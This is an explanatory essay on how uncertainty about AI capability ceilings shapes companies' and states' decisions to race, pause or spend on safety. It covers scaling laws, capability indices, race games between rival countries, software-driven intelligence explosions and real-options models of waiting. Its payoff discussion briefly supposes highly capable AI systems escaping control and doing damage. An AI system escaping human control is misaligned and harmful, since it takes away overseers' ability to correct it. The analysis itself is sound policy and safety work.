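# How uncertainty about AI capability ceilings affects racing, pausing and safety spending

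## What a capability ceiling is and what is uncertain about it

AI companies improve their models largely by scaling, which means putting more computing power, data and training into each generation. A *capability ceiling* is the level of ability beyond which further spending on the available methods brings little or no gain. Nobody knows how far away that level is, so a company may have to commit billions of dollars to a larger training run without knowing whether it will produce a much better model or one that customers can hardly tell from the last. A rival faces the same choice at the same time. If the rival goes ahead and its run works, a company that held back falls behind and may never catch up.

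Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest more than $700 billion in AI in 2026, according to noamsmall in *The Great Intelligence Plateau*. But the size of the investment alone does not decide who gains. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He added that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). So companies are betting on better methods as well as larger training runs.

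A company's or state's beliefs about the ceiling affect how hard it races, meaning how much it speeds up AI development because it has a rival, which usually reduces safety. They also affect whether it would pause (stop capability work for a time) and how much money, staff and computing power it devotes to making its systems less dangerous.

### Ceilings, plateaus and shortages

The philosopher Toby Ord pictures a ceiling as a horizontal line that the curve of capability cannot cross. In Ord (2026), *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the simplest equation for growth under such a line is the logistic one:

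dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

If capability grows logistically, at a rate k when it is far below the ceiling, its growth rate falls to 0.5k halfway to the ceiling. Growth today would be 0.99k if the ceiling were 100 times today's level and 0.999k if it were 1,000 times today's level, and no realistic measurement of AI progress could distinguish the two. So if real progress is anything like logistic, steady growth is weak evidence about the ceiling's height until capability is fairly close to it.

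A capability ceiling could come from many different limits. Ord's list begins with the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Below that come limits on what a given stock of energy and matter can support, then the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, and of the available training data. A rise in capability could also stall earlier because of a flaw in the system that began it. The nearer limits matter most to a company choosing its next investment, and those can move when somebody finds a better method. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect radically new methods to appear largely in response to hitting the ceiling of the old ones. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if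 one counts large collectives of AI systems, because copying, speed and memory all improve with more computing power. That argument is about machines in general, and they concede that nobody fully understands the limits of present methods.

A *plateau* is a period in which capability grows little although spending continues. It does not necessarily mean that capability has reached a ceiling, and a plateau in one training method may not be a plateau in capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), gives figures for how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models kept improving over that period through reinforcement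 learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining figure but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Someone watching only pretraining could therefore have mistaken its plateau for a capability ceiling. Pretraining has since picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate that OpenAI's figure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025. Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 does not depend on that dispute.

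Tests also have ceilings. Once a model answers every question on a test correctly, its score on that test can't rise, even if its abilities keep improving.

Shortages are another matter again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls after 2025. It gives four possible causes: diminishing returns from larger runs, limited access to computing power or other inputs, a sharp fall in investment, and a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. On a chart all of these would look alike. To a company deciding what to do they are quite different, because a shortage of chips or electricity ends when somebody builds more factories or power stations, and then the race resumes from where it stopped. (Data fits under both headings. A company that can buy or generate more of it has a shortage; if the needed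 information does not exist in any usable form, Ord's word "ceiling" seems right.)

If investors come to believe that the capability ceiling is low, they stop funding larger training runs, and the resulting slowdown in progress looks like evidence of a low ceiling.

### Four things one can be unsure about

People who say they are "uncertain about the ceiling" may mean any of four things.

*How high it is.* Hobbs (2026), writing for the OECD in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, considers everything from a plateau at about today's level to systems that broadly surpass humans plausible by 2030. The bottom of that range has since risen because OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, but the range is still wide. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, also argues for wide margins of error, because the current approach is working and may keep working, but something may also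 turn out to be harder than anyone thought. The ceiling's height most directly affects the decision to invest. A company will want to pay for a larger training run if it puts the ceiling far above human ability, but will cancel the run and spend the money on products if it puts the ceiling just above its current model.

Two companies can agree on how high the ceiling is and still disagree by decades about when AI will reach it. One reason is that progress may depend on new ideas, and a company can't schedule a discovery the way it schedules a purchase of chips. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a study by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, finds it uncertain how much further progress will need fundamental innovation rather than more computing power. The date also depends on any limits to how fast AI can improve. Ord notes that if each round of improvement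 takes some minimum time, growth can settle into a steady rate even when no ceiling is near. Timing affects which safety work is worth doing. A five-year research programme is worth funding if dangerous systems are ten years away, but useless against them if they are two years away.

*Who will get there first.* A company with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first, but a company with a two-month lead cannot, even if it holds the same views on the ceiling's height, date and danger. The size of the lead may itself depend on the ceiling, since followers can catch up once the leader reaches a low one. Ord warns of the reverse case, in which AI systems help to build their successors and a lead of a few months widens until the winner takes everything.

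Governments that agree on where the ceiling is can still want opposite policies if they disagree about how dangerous the systems below it are. Suppose two governments both expect progress to level off soon, at the level of a good human expert. One thinks such systems could help a small group make a pathogen, and wants strict limits now. The other regards them as ordinary software. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* allows for this kind of disagreement because its five scenarios share three trajectories of technical progress, and those on the same trajectory differ on other uncertain factors.

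The *ceiling belief*, q, is the probability that an actor assigns to the ceiling being high enough for transformative and dangerous AI. It summarizes some of this uncertainty in a single number, which is useful in equations, but it combines how capable AI can become with how dangerous it would be. An actor might have a low q because they expect progress to stop soon, or because they expect it to go very far and do little harm.

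### Putting a value on a training run

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. *Net present value* also subtracts what the investment costs and discounts later money, because a dollar in two years is worth less than a dollar now.

In an invented example, a training run costs $5 billion today and any earnings arrive in two years. The new model earns $14 billion if the ceiling is high and $1 billion if it is low. If q, the probability of a high ceiling, is 50%, the expected earnings are $7.5 billion. Discounted at 10% a year, they are worth $6.2 billion now, so the net present value is about $1.2 billion and the run looks worth buying. If q is 30%, the net present value is a loss of about $1 billion. The break-even point is a q of roughly 39%, so two well-informed boards could look at the same evidence, differ by a few percentage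 points in their estimates of q, and make opposite decisions about the run.

The calculation treats the choice as now or never, although a company that waits might learn something about the ceiling first. It counts only the company's own gains and losses, so it gives little weight to a disaster that would mostly harm other people. It also leaves out rivals.

### Two games between rivals

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, though the result may be bad for everyone.

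In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a small model to show how two quite different games can arise from the same race. Two countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each picks a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that arrives first gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophe or some other harm to everyone.

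Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but reduces its payoff by c. The country benefits overall only if the increase is larger than c. The paper uses only letters for these quantities, but if A were 100, B were 20 and x were 0.25, the increase would be 0.25 × 80, or 20.

Suppose first that c is 10. In each cell the first number is Country 1's expected payoff and the second is Country 2's.

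| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 10) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating, whatever Country 2 does. It gets 70 instead of 60 if Country 2 holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if Country 2 accelerates. The same reasoning applies to Country 2, so both accelerate and get 50 each, when both could have had 60 by holding back. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, neither country can put much trust in the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own.

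Now raise c to 40 and leave the rest alone.

| Coordination game (c = 40) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 0, 40 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 prefers to be careful too, since it gets a payoff of 60 rather than 40. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 prefers to accelerate too, since it gets 20 rather than 0. This is a *coordination game*, with one equilibrium in which both countries are careful and another in which both race. Neither country gains by racing against a careful rival, but each might still race if it fears the other will. Inspections and credible signals can reduce that fear, so they can help more here than in the prisoner's dilemma.

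The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each and ordinary earnings until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, accelerating against a careful rival is worth 10 points. Suppose a country also earns 2 points a round less by accelerating than by keeping to the baseline pace, perhaps because haste causes accidents. If the hazard rate is 50% a round, the countries can expect only one round of ordinary earnings before AGI arrives, so they race because the 2 points lost are less than the 10 gained. If the hazard rate is 10% and the prize and danger are unchanged, they can expect nine such rounds. The baseline pace then earns 18 points more before AGI arrives, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

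### A larger prize and a larger danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI is certain to arrive. If it instead arrives only with probability q, and a low ceiling brings neither a prize nor a catastrophe, then the gain from accelerating and the cost c are both multiplied by q, so which of them is larger does not change. Greater confidence in a high ceiling therefore raises the stakes of the one-shot game but does not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, or the reverse.

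The height of the ceiling, however, can change A, B and c themselves. More capable systems would presumably be worth more to whoever controls them first, and do more damage if they escaped control or fell into the wrong hands. Suppose a higher ceiling doubles the gap between winner and loser in the first table, so that accelerating brings 40 instead of 20. If the shared cost rises from 10 to 15, the temptation to race grows from 10 points to 25. If the cost rises to 50, the temptation disappears and the two countries are in a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues keep the reward and the danger independent, and they list a link between them among the changes that could alter what the players do.

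## The evidence for and against a ceiling, and how beliefs have moved

Researchers cannot observe a ceiling before AI reaches it. They can only extrapolate from how AI has improved so far, so an actor's belief about the ceiling depends a good deal on which curve they extrapolate. In late 2024, many people concluded from one curve that progress was running out, while another curve was turning upwards.

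### What a scaling law predicts

AI companies first gained confidence in larger training runs from *scaling laws*, formulas that relate the resources used in training to how well a model predicts text. The usual measure of prediction is *loss*, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half. A loss of zero would mean that it was always certain and right.

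In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The podcast CoRecursive uses their charts to explain why adding more chips worked so well. For computing power C, used as efficiently as possible, the relation was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. With fixed methods and prices, each further 11% cut requires ten times the spending. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce that increase.

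That formula has no ceiling, since loss keeps falling as long as developers keep spending more on training. A company can still run out of money while loss is falling exactly as predicted. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula by adding a constant that sets a floor on loss, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. It isn't obvious that capability has a ceiling at the same point, because a model near that floor would have to predict the next line of a difficult proof about as well as anything could.

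The larger problem is that loss is an average over every token, including thousands of easy ones, while a model's usefulness or danger may depend on a few hard ones. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, but reported in 2023 that some of the model's abilities were hard to predict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A company can therefore predict the loss of its next run fairly well without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers.

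### Measuring capability directly

The alternative is to give models tests, but models soon approach the highest possible score on a single test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method resembles chess ratings. Each model has one capability number, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how quickly scores on it rise. The expected score then follows an S-curve:

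score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. When models approach full marks on one test, harder tests distinguish between them instead. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Earlier record-setting models, which were not reasoning models, had gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 earlier record-setters.

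A straight line on this index is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it looks. The statistical model determines the size of a point, so we can't tell whether a rise from 160 to 170 is as large an improvement as one from 130 to 140. The index also needs a supply of tests that the best models still fail. If test-writers fall behind, it will flatten even if AI keeps improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

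### What people believed, 2020 to 2025

From 2020 to 2023, the scaling laws gave companies reason to expect that larger models would keep getting better, and the models did improve. On an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI scored GPT-3.5 (March 2022) at 119 and GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126.

Confidence in scaling weakened in November 2024, when The Information and Reuters reported that new, larger models were improving less than their makers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested the pretraining approach "may be hitting a wall". He noted that companies were turning to reasoning instead, which was awkward for lawmakers who had assumed that more pretraining would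 lead to more capable AI.

That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The question covered only current approaches and only general intelligence, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" while expecting new methods to get there in five years. The result is therefore weak evidence about how high the ceiling is, although people often cite it that way.

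Capability gains were accelerating throughout this period. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and cited a 40% acceleration in METR's *time horizon* in October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a follow-up report of April 2026, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. Both the index and the time horizon rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be. There was some basis for saying that pretraining gains had slowed, but not for inferring that AI was near its ceiling.

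OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to support the pessimists. It was the company's largest model, but it scored 138 on the index, below the 143 of o1, a smaller reasoning model released two months earlier. Many users found it underwhelming for its price. GPT-5 disappointed far more people that August, and *The New Yorker* asked in a headline what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly the 150.1 given for its release date by the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to the reasoning models. GPT-5 was one of the models used to fit that line, so the match is not a successful forecast. But progress had not slowed, and the disappointment seems to have reflected the hopes people attached to the name.

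In November 2025 opinion moved the other way, and again there had been little sign of the change in the index. The programmer Willison (2026) called that month's coding models an inflection point, at which models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". One of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 150 on the index, the same as GPT-5 in August and about four points below the trend for record-setting models.

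A likely explanation is reliability. The OpenAI researcher Yann Dubois says in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that progress felt sudden because models' error rate at each step had fallen enough to make them reliable for practical use. Suppose a coding job takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model now finishes most jobs instead of failing most of them. The same arithmetic applies to a long cyberattack, so capability could level off on a test of short tasks and still rise steeply in the uses that matter for safety.

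When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that progress had been "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements" in the medium term, as quoted by the satirical news site tokenfeed.

### The acceleration of 2026

Pachocki's data explain both halves of that remark. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not seen in training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes the results as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. By Raschka's definition, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

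Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A company would take a little over five months to get from 0.76 to 0.69 at the new rate, and about three years at the old one. Two people who disagree only about which line to extend could therefore make quite different plans.

Neither line can continue for long. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in about five years, which would require code to be perfectly predictable. OpenAI's loss curve will certainly flatten at some point, and people will probably call that the ceiling, as they did in 2024.

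The chart also makes it hard to learn much about scaling laws, because it plots loss against the date. Raschka would like to see the same plot with computing power on the horizontal axis. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, a power law makes loss fall by a constant percentage, so the yearly drop should slowly shrink. A sevenfold steepening has to come from a sudden burst of computing power, better methods, or a fault in the measurement. OpenAI has not published the information needed to distinguish a burst of computing power from better methods.

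Mowshowitz mentions that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Ord objects that newer models train on more code, which would exaggerate gains on a test made of code.

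Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence on Ord's objection. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text written after their training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his conclusions did not depend on which he used. The objection now looks weaker, though OpenAI's mixture of training data may differ from those of the open models.

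Anthropic's figures show a similar trend to OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling law paper, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

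Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to relying on it because it misses reinforcement learning. The following figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, and the scores are on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
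| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Like GPT-4o and o3, three versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses but different scores (130, 133 and 140). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models in the table but the second-lowest score, so a lower loss does not guarantee a more capable model when later training differs.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress is not reflected in loss. Among the open models he studied, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 index points a year, about 52% of the pace of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the leading companies, which he stresses is far from certain, a complete halt in pretraining would only halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, since companies would move their researchers and chips to the methods that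 still worked. But those methods could reach limits of their own once all progress depended on them.

The index has also risen. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, implied a record of about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that week. That score is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. It counts against a nearby ceiling, but one score is not yet enough to show that the trend has steepened.

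### A lasting change or a one-off

The reason progress sped up matters a great deal for beliefs about the ceiling. The old pace may return if companies have just worked through a backlog, but the pace could keep rising if AI has begun to speed up its own development.

gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had a backlog of research to apply. The company is widely said to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend in the loss curve coincides with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, once the engineers had fixed the problem, they could apply two years of accumulated ideas and use computing power that had grown meanwhile. gw treats this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact. It fits the timing well,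 and it predicts that the curve will ease once the backlog is gone. It doesn't explain Anthropic's November model, although a single model is weak evidence.

Capability scores allow a similar reading. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that each company sped up once, with OpenAI's progress roughly doubling in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's doing the same only in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, so coding agents aren't needed to explain its speed-up. Nobody credited agents for the 2024 speed-up, because they were not good enough then. Another commenter, dprkay, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times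 the earlier one, fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. A jump is little evidence about future progress, whereas a steeper slope indicates that something is still driving faster progress, and with so few models it is difficult to tell how much of the gain came from each.

Google DeepMind's experience also counts against a general take-off. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. The evidence covers only one company up to that autumn, and by the end of November its chief technologist,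 Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

### Whether self-improvement would fizzle

Suppose AI does take over AI research. Sceptics argue that it could still run into a ceiling, because good ideas get harder to find and software alone cannot supply more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one version of this argument using a parameter, r:

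r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, doubling the research effort makes algorithms four times as efficient. When the researchers are themselves AI systems, more efficient algorithms let the same chips do more research, which improves the algorithms further. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round yields a larger gain than the last. If r is below 1, the gains shrink and progress peters out, even with AI systems doing all the research around the clock.

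Sceptics argue that past data make r look too high, because many algorithms help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies have been enlarging their runs for years, so some of the gains they attribute to better algorithms come from using those algorithms with more computing power. In a software-only explosion, the chips stay roughly fixed, so this benefit disappears.

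Davidson agrees with the direction of the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's rather than one from 2020. He gives another made-up example, in which a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations and matching it with 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶, an apparent efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. At 2025 levels of computing power, the new algorithms improve efficiency by only 2.5 times. The corrected growth rate is about 24% lower than the apparent one. This correction would hardly matter if the uncorrected r were 3, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle.

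Training the new algorithms with last year's computing power and measuring how well they do would settle the size of the correction. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish this comparison.

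## The value of waiting to learn where the ceiling is

A company that expects better evidence about the ceiling can postpone a large investment until the evidence arrives, instead of deciding now whether to invest. *Real-options theory*, the branch of economics that calculates what postponement is worth, is named after the financial option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price without obliging them to. Similarly, a company that could build a data centre can pay for it now or wait to see whether it becomes more or less valuable. *Option value* is the value of keeping a costly, irreversible decision open until more is known.

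### One investor with no rival

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when a single investor should stop waiting and invest in a project. The project costs C and is worth V, the present value of everything it will earn. The investor knows V today, but V changes at random, so next year's V is uncertain. An investor who can't undo the investment should wait until V exceeds C by some margin, because investing gives up the chance to stay out if V falls. The ordinary rule, which is to invest as soon as V exceeds C, ignores the value of that chance.

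A better plan is to pick a threshold, V\*, and invest when V first reaches it. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare this with a shop setting a price. A higher price brings more profit per sale but fewer sales, and a higher threshold brings more profit but later. If the project is worth V₀ today, the expected profit, discounted to today, is

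(V₀ / V\*)^b × (V\* − C)

The first factor shrinks as the threshold rises and the second grows. Their product is largest at

V\* = b/(b − 1) × C

Here b is the root above 1 of the quadratic

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0

Here r is the interest rate, and σ is the volatility, measured as the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The payout rate δ is the yearly return, as a share of V, that an investor misses by not yet owning the finished project.

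Suppose r and δ are both 5%. At a volatility of 20%, b is 2.16 and the threshold is 1.86 times the cost. At 40%, b falls to 1.44 and the multiple rises to 3.30. The owner of a planned data centre that costs $10 billion should therefore build it only once it is worth $18.6 billion at the lower volatility, or $33 billion at the higher. McDonald and Siegel also give a special case in which V has no expected growth and its variance, σ², equals the interest rate. The investor should then wait until the project is worth exactly twice its cost.

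A project that costs $10 billion to build and is worth $10 billion has a net present value of zero. At 20% volatility, though, the right to build it later is worth about $2.2 billion.

More uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable and makes investors slower to take it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of the oil industry in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen but had also become harder to predict, and oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. An AI company unsure of the ceiling could similarly secure land and grid connections and delay ordering chips.

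Waiting is less attractive when δ is high, because the investor misses more income, and when the opportunity might vanish. McDonald and Siegel allow for a constant chance per year that V suddenly drops to zero, perhaps because somebody else brings out a better product. This chance adds to the discount rate. A 10% annual chance lowers the multiple in the 20% volatility case from 1.86 to about 1.4. This is a crude way to model a rival, since the rival never reacts, but it already shows that competition reduces the value of waiting.

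### A high ceiling or a low one

The formula suits a value that changes a little every day. Beliefs about the ceiling might instead change all at once, when a new generation of models works or fails, and a simpler example fits that case better.

Suppose an AI investment costs 100. It pays 300 if the ceiling is high and 40 if the ceiling is low, and the company's ceiling belief, q, is 0.4. (The payoffs are present values at the time of investing.) Investing now is worth

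0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 40 − 100 = 44

Now suppose that everyone will know the answer in a year, whatever the company does. The company can wait, invest if the ceiling turns out to be high, and keep its money otherwise. At a discount rate of 10%, this plan is worth

0.4 × (300 − 100) / 1.1 = 72.7

So the company should wait, even though investing now would make a decent expected profit. Pindyck would count the lost option as part of the cost of investing. The company would then be paying 100 in cash and giving up an option worth 72.7 to get an asset worth 144.

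The company gains 28.7 by waiting. Waiting avoids a 60% chance of losing 60, which is worth 36, but it delays the profit from a high ceiling by a year, which costs 7.3. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that investing now is justified only if the cost of delay exceeds the size of the possible mistake multiplied by the chance that new information will reveal it.

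Good news doesn't appear in that rule, and economists call this Bernanke's *bad news principle*. If the low-ceiling payoff in the example drops from 40 to zero, the gain from waiting rises from 28.7 to 52.7. If the high-ceiling payoff rises from 300 to 500, the gain from waiting falls to 21.5, because waiting delays a larger profit. A company waits because it fears being stuck with a data centre it can't fill, and the hope of superintelligence is, if anything, a reason to invest sooner.

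Waiting is also worthwhile only if the company might learn something during the year. Bernanke points out that uncertainty which will not shrink soon has no effect on the decision. If the company must decide at the end of the year regardless, waiting is still worthwhile when the chance of getting a clear answer by then is above roughly 12%, a low threshold. But a wrong answer could do more damage than no answer. A company that had treated the gloomy reports of November 2024 as conclusive would have cancelled its plans while capability gains were accelerating.

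### A rival who might take the prize

Let h be the chance that a rival takes the whole prize during the year of waiting, and suppose that investing now would have secured it. Waiting is then worth (1 − h) × 72.7. If h is above about 0.40, this is less than the 44 that investing now is worth, so the company should invest at once.

Greater uncertainty about the payoffs makes the company more willing to wait. If the payoffs are 330 and 20 instead of 300 and 40, the average is the same and investing now is still worth 44, but waiting without a rival is worth 83.6. Waiting is then better than investing now as long as h is below about 0.47.

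Greater confidence in a high ceiling has the opposite effect, and a strong one. The table keeps the original payoffs and changes only q.

| Ceiling belief (q) | Value of investing now | Value of waiting, no rival | Highest h at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 54.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 72.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 90.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 109.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 122 | 127.3 | 0.04 |
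| 0.8 | 148 | 145.5 | none |

If q is below about 0.23, investing now would lose money on average. If q is above about 0.77, the company should invest now even if it has no rivals. Between those values, the decision depends on how likely a rival is to take the prize, and as q rises, a smaller chance of that is enough to justify investing now. At a q of 0.3, the company should wait even if a rival is more likely than not to take the prize, but at 0.6 it should invest now if that chance is one in eight.

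The rival's speed also affects how likely a clear answer must be for a year's wait to be worthwhile for the company. With an h of 0.2, the chance must be above about 46%, compared with 12% when there is no rival.

### When both rivals can wait

In this example, the chance that the rival moves doesn't depend on what the company does. A real rival is making the same calculation as the company, and its decision to move depends partly on whether it expects the company to move first. Economists model this with *option games*, which combine real options with game theory.

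The most useful of these models here is Weeds (2002), *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*. Two identical firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research towards the same patent. Once a firm starts, it has a constant hazard rate of success, and the first to succeed takes the whole patent. The patent's value changes randomly over time, so each firm would like to see it rise before committing any money. Each firm decides only how valuable the patent must be before it starts.

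The firms may end up in a *preemption equilibrium*, where one starts early and the other follows later. Suppose both planned to start when the patent reached some high value. Each would gain by starting slightly before the other and facing no active rival for a while, so the first start moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. By then, competition has destroyed much of the option value.

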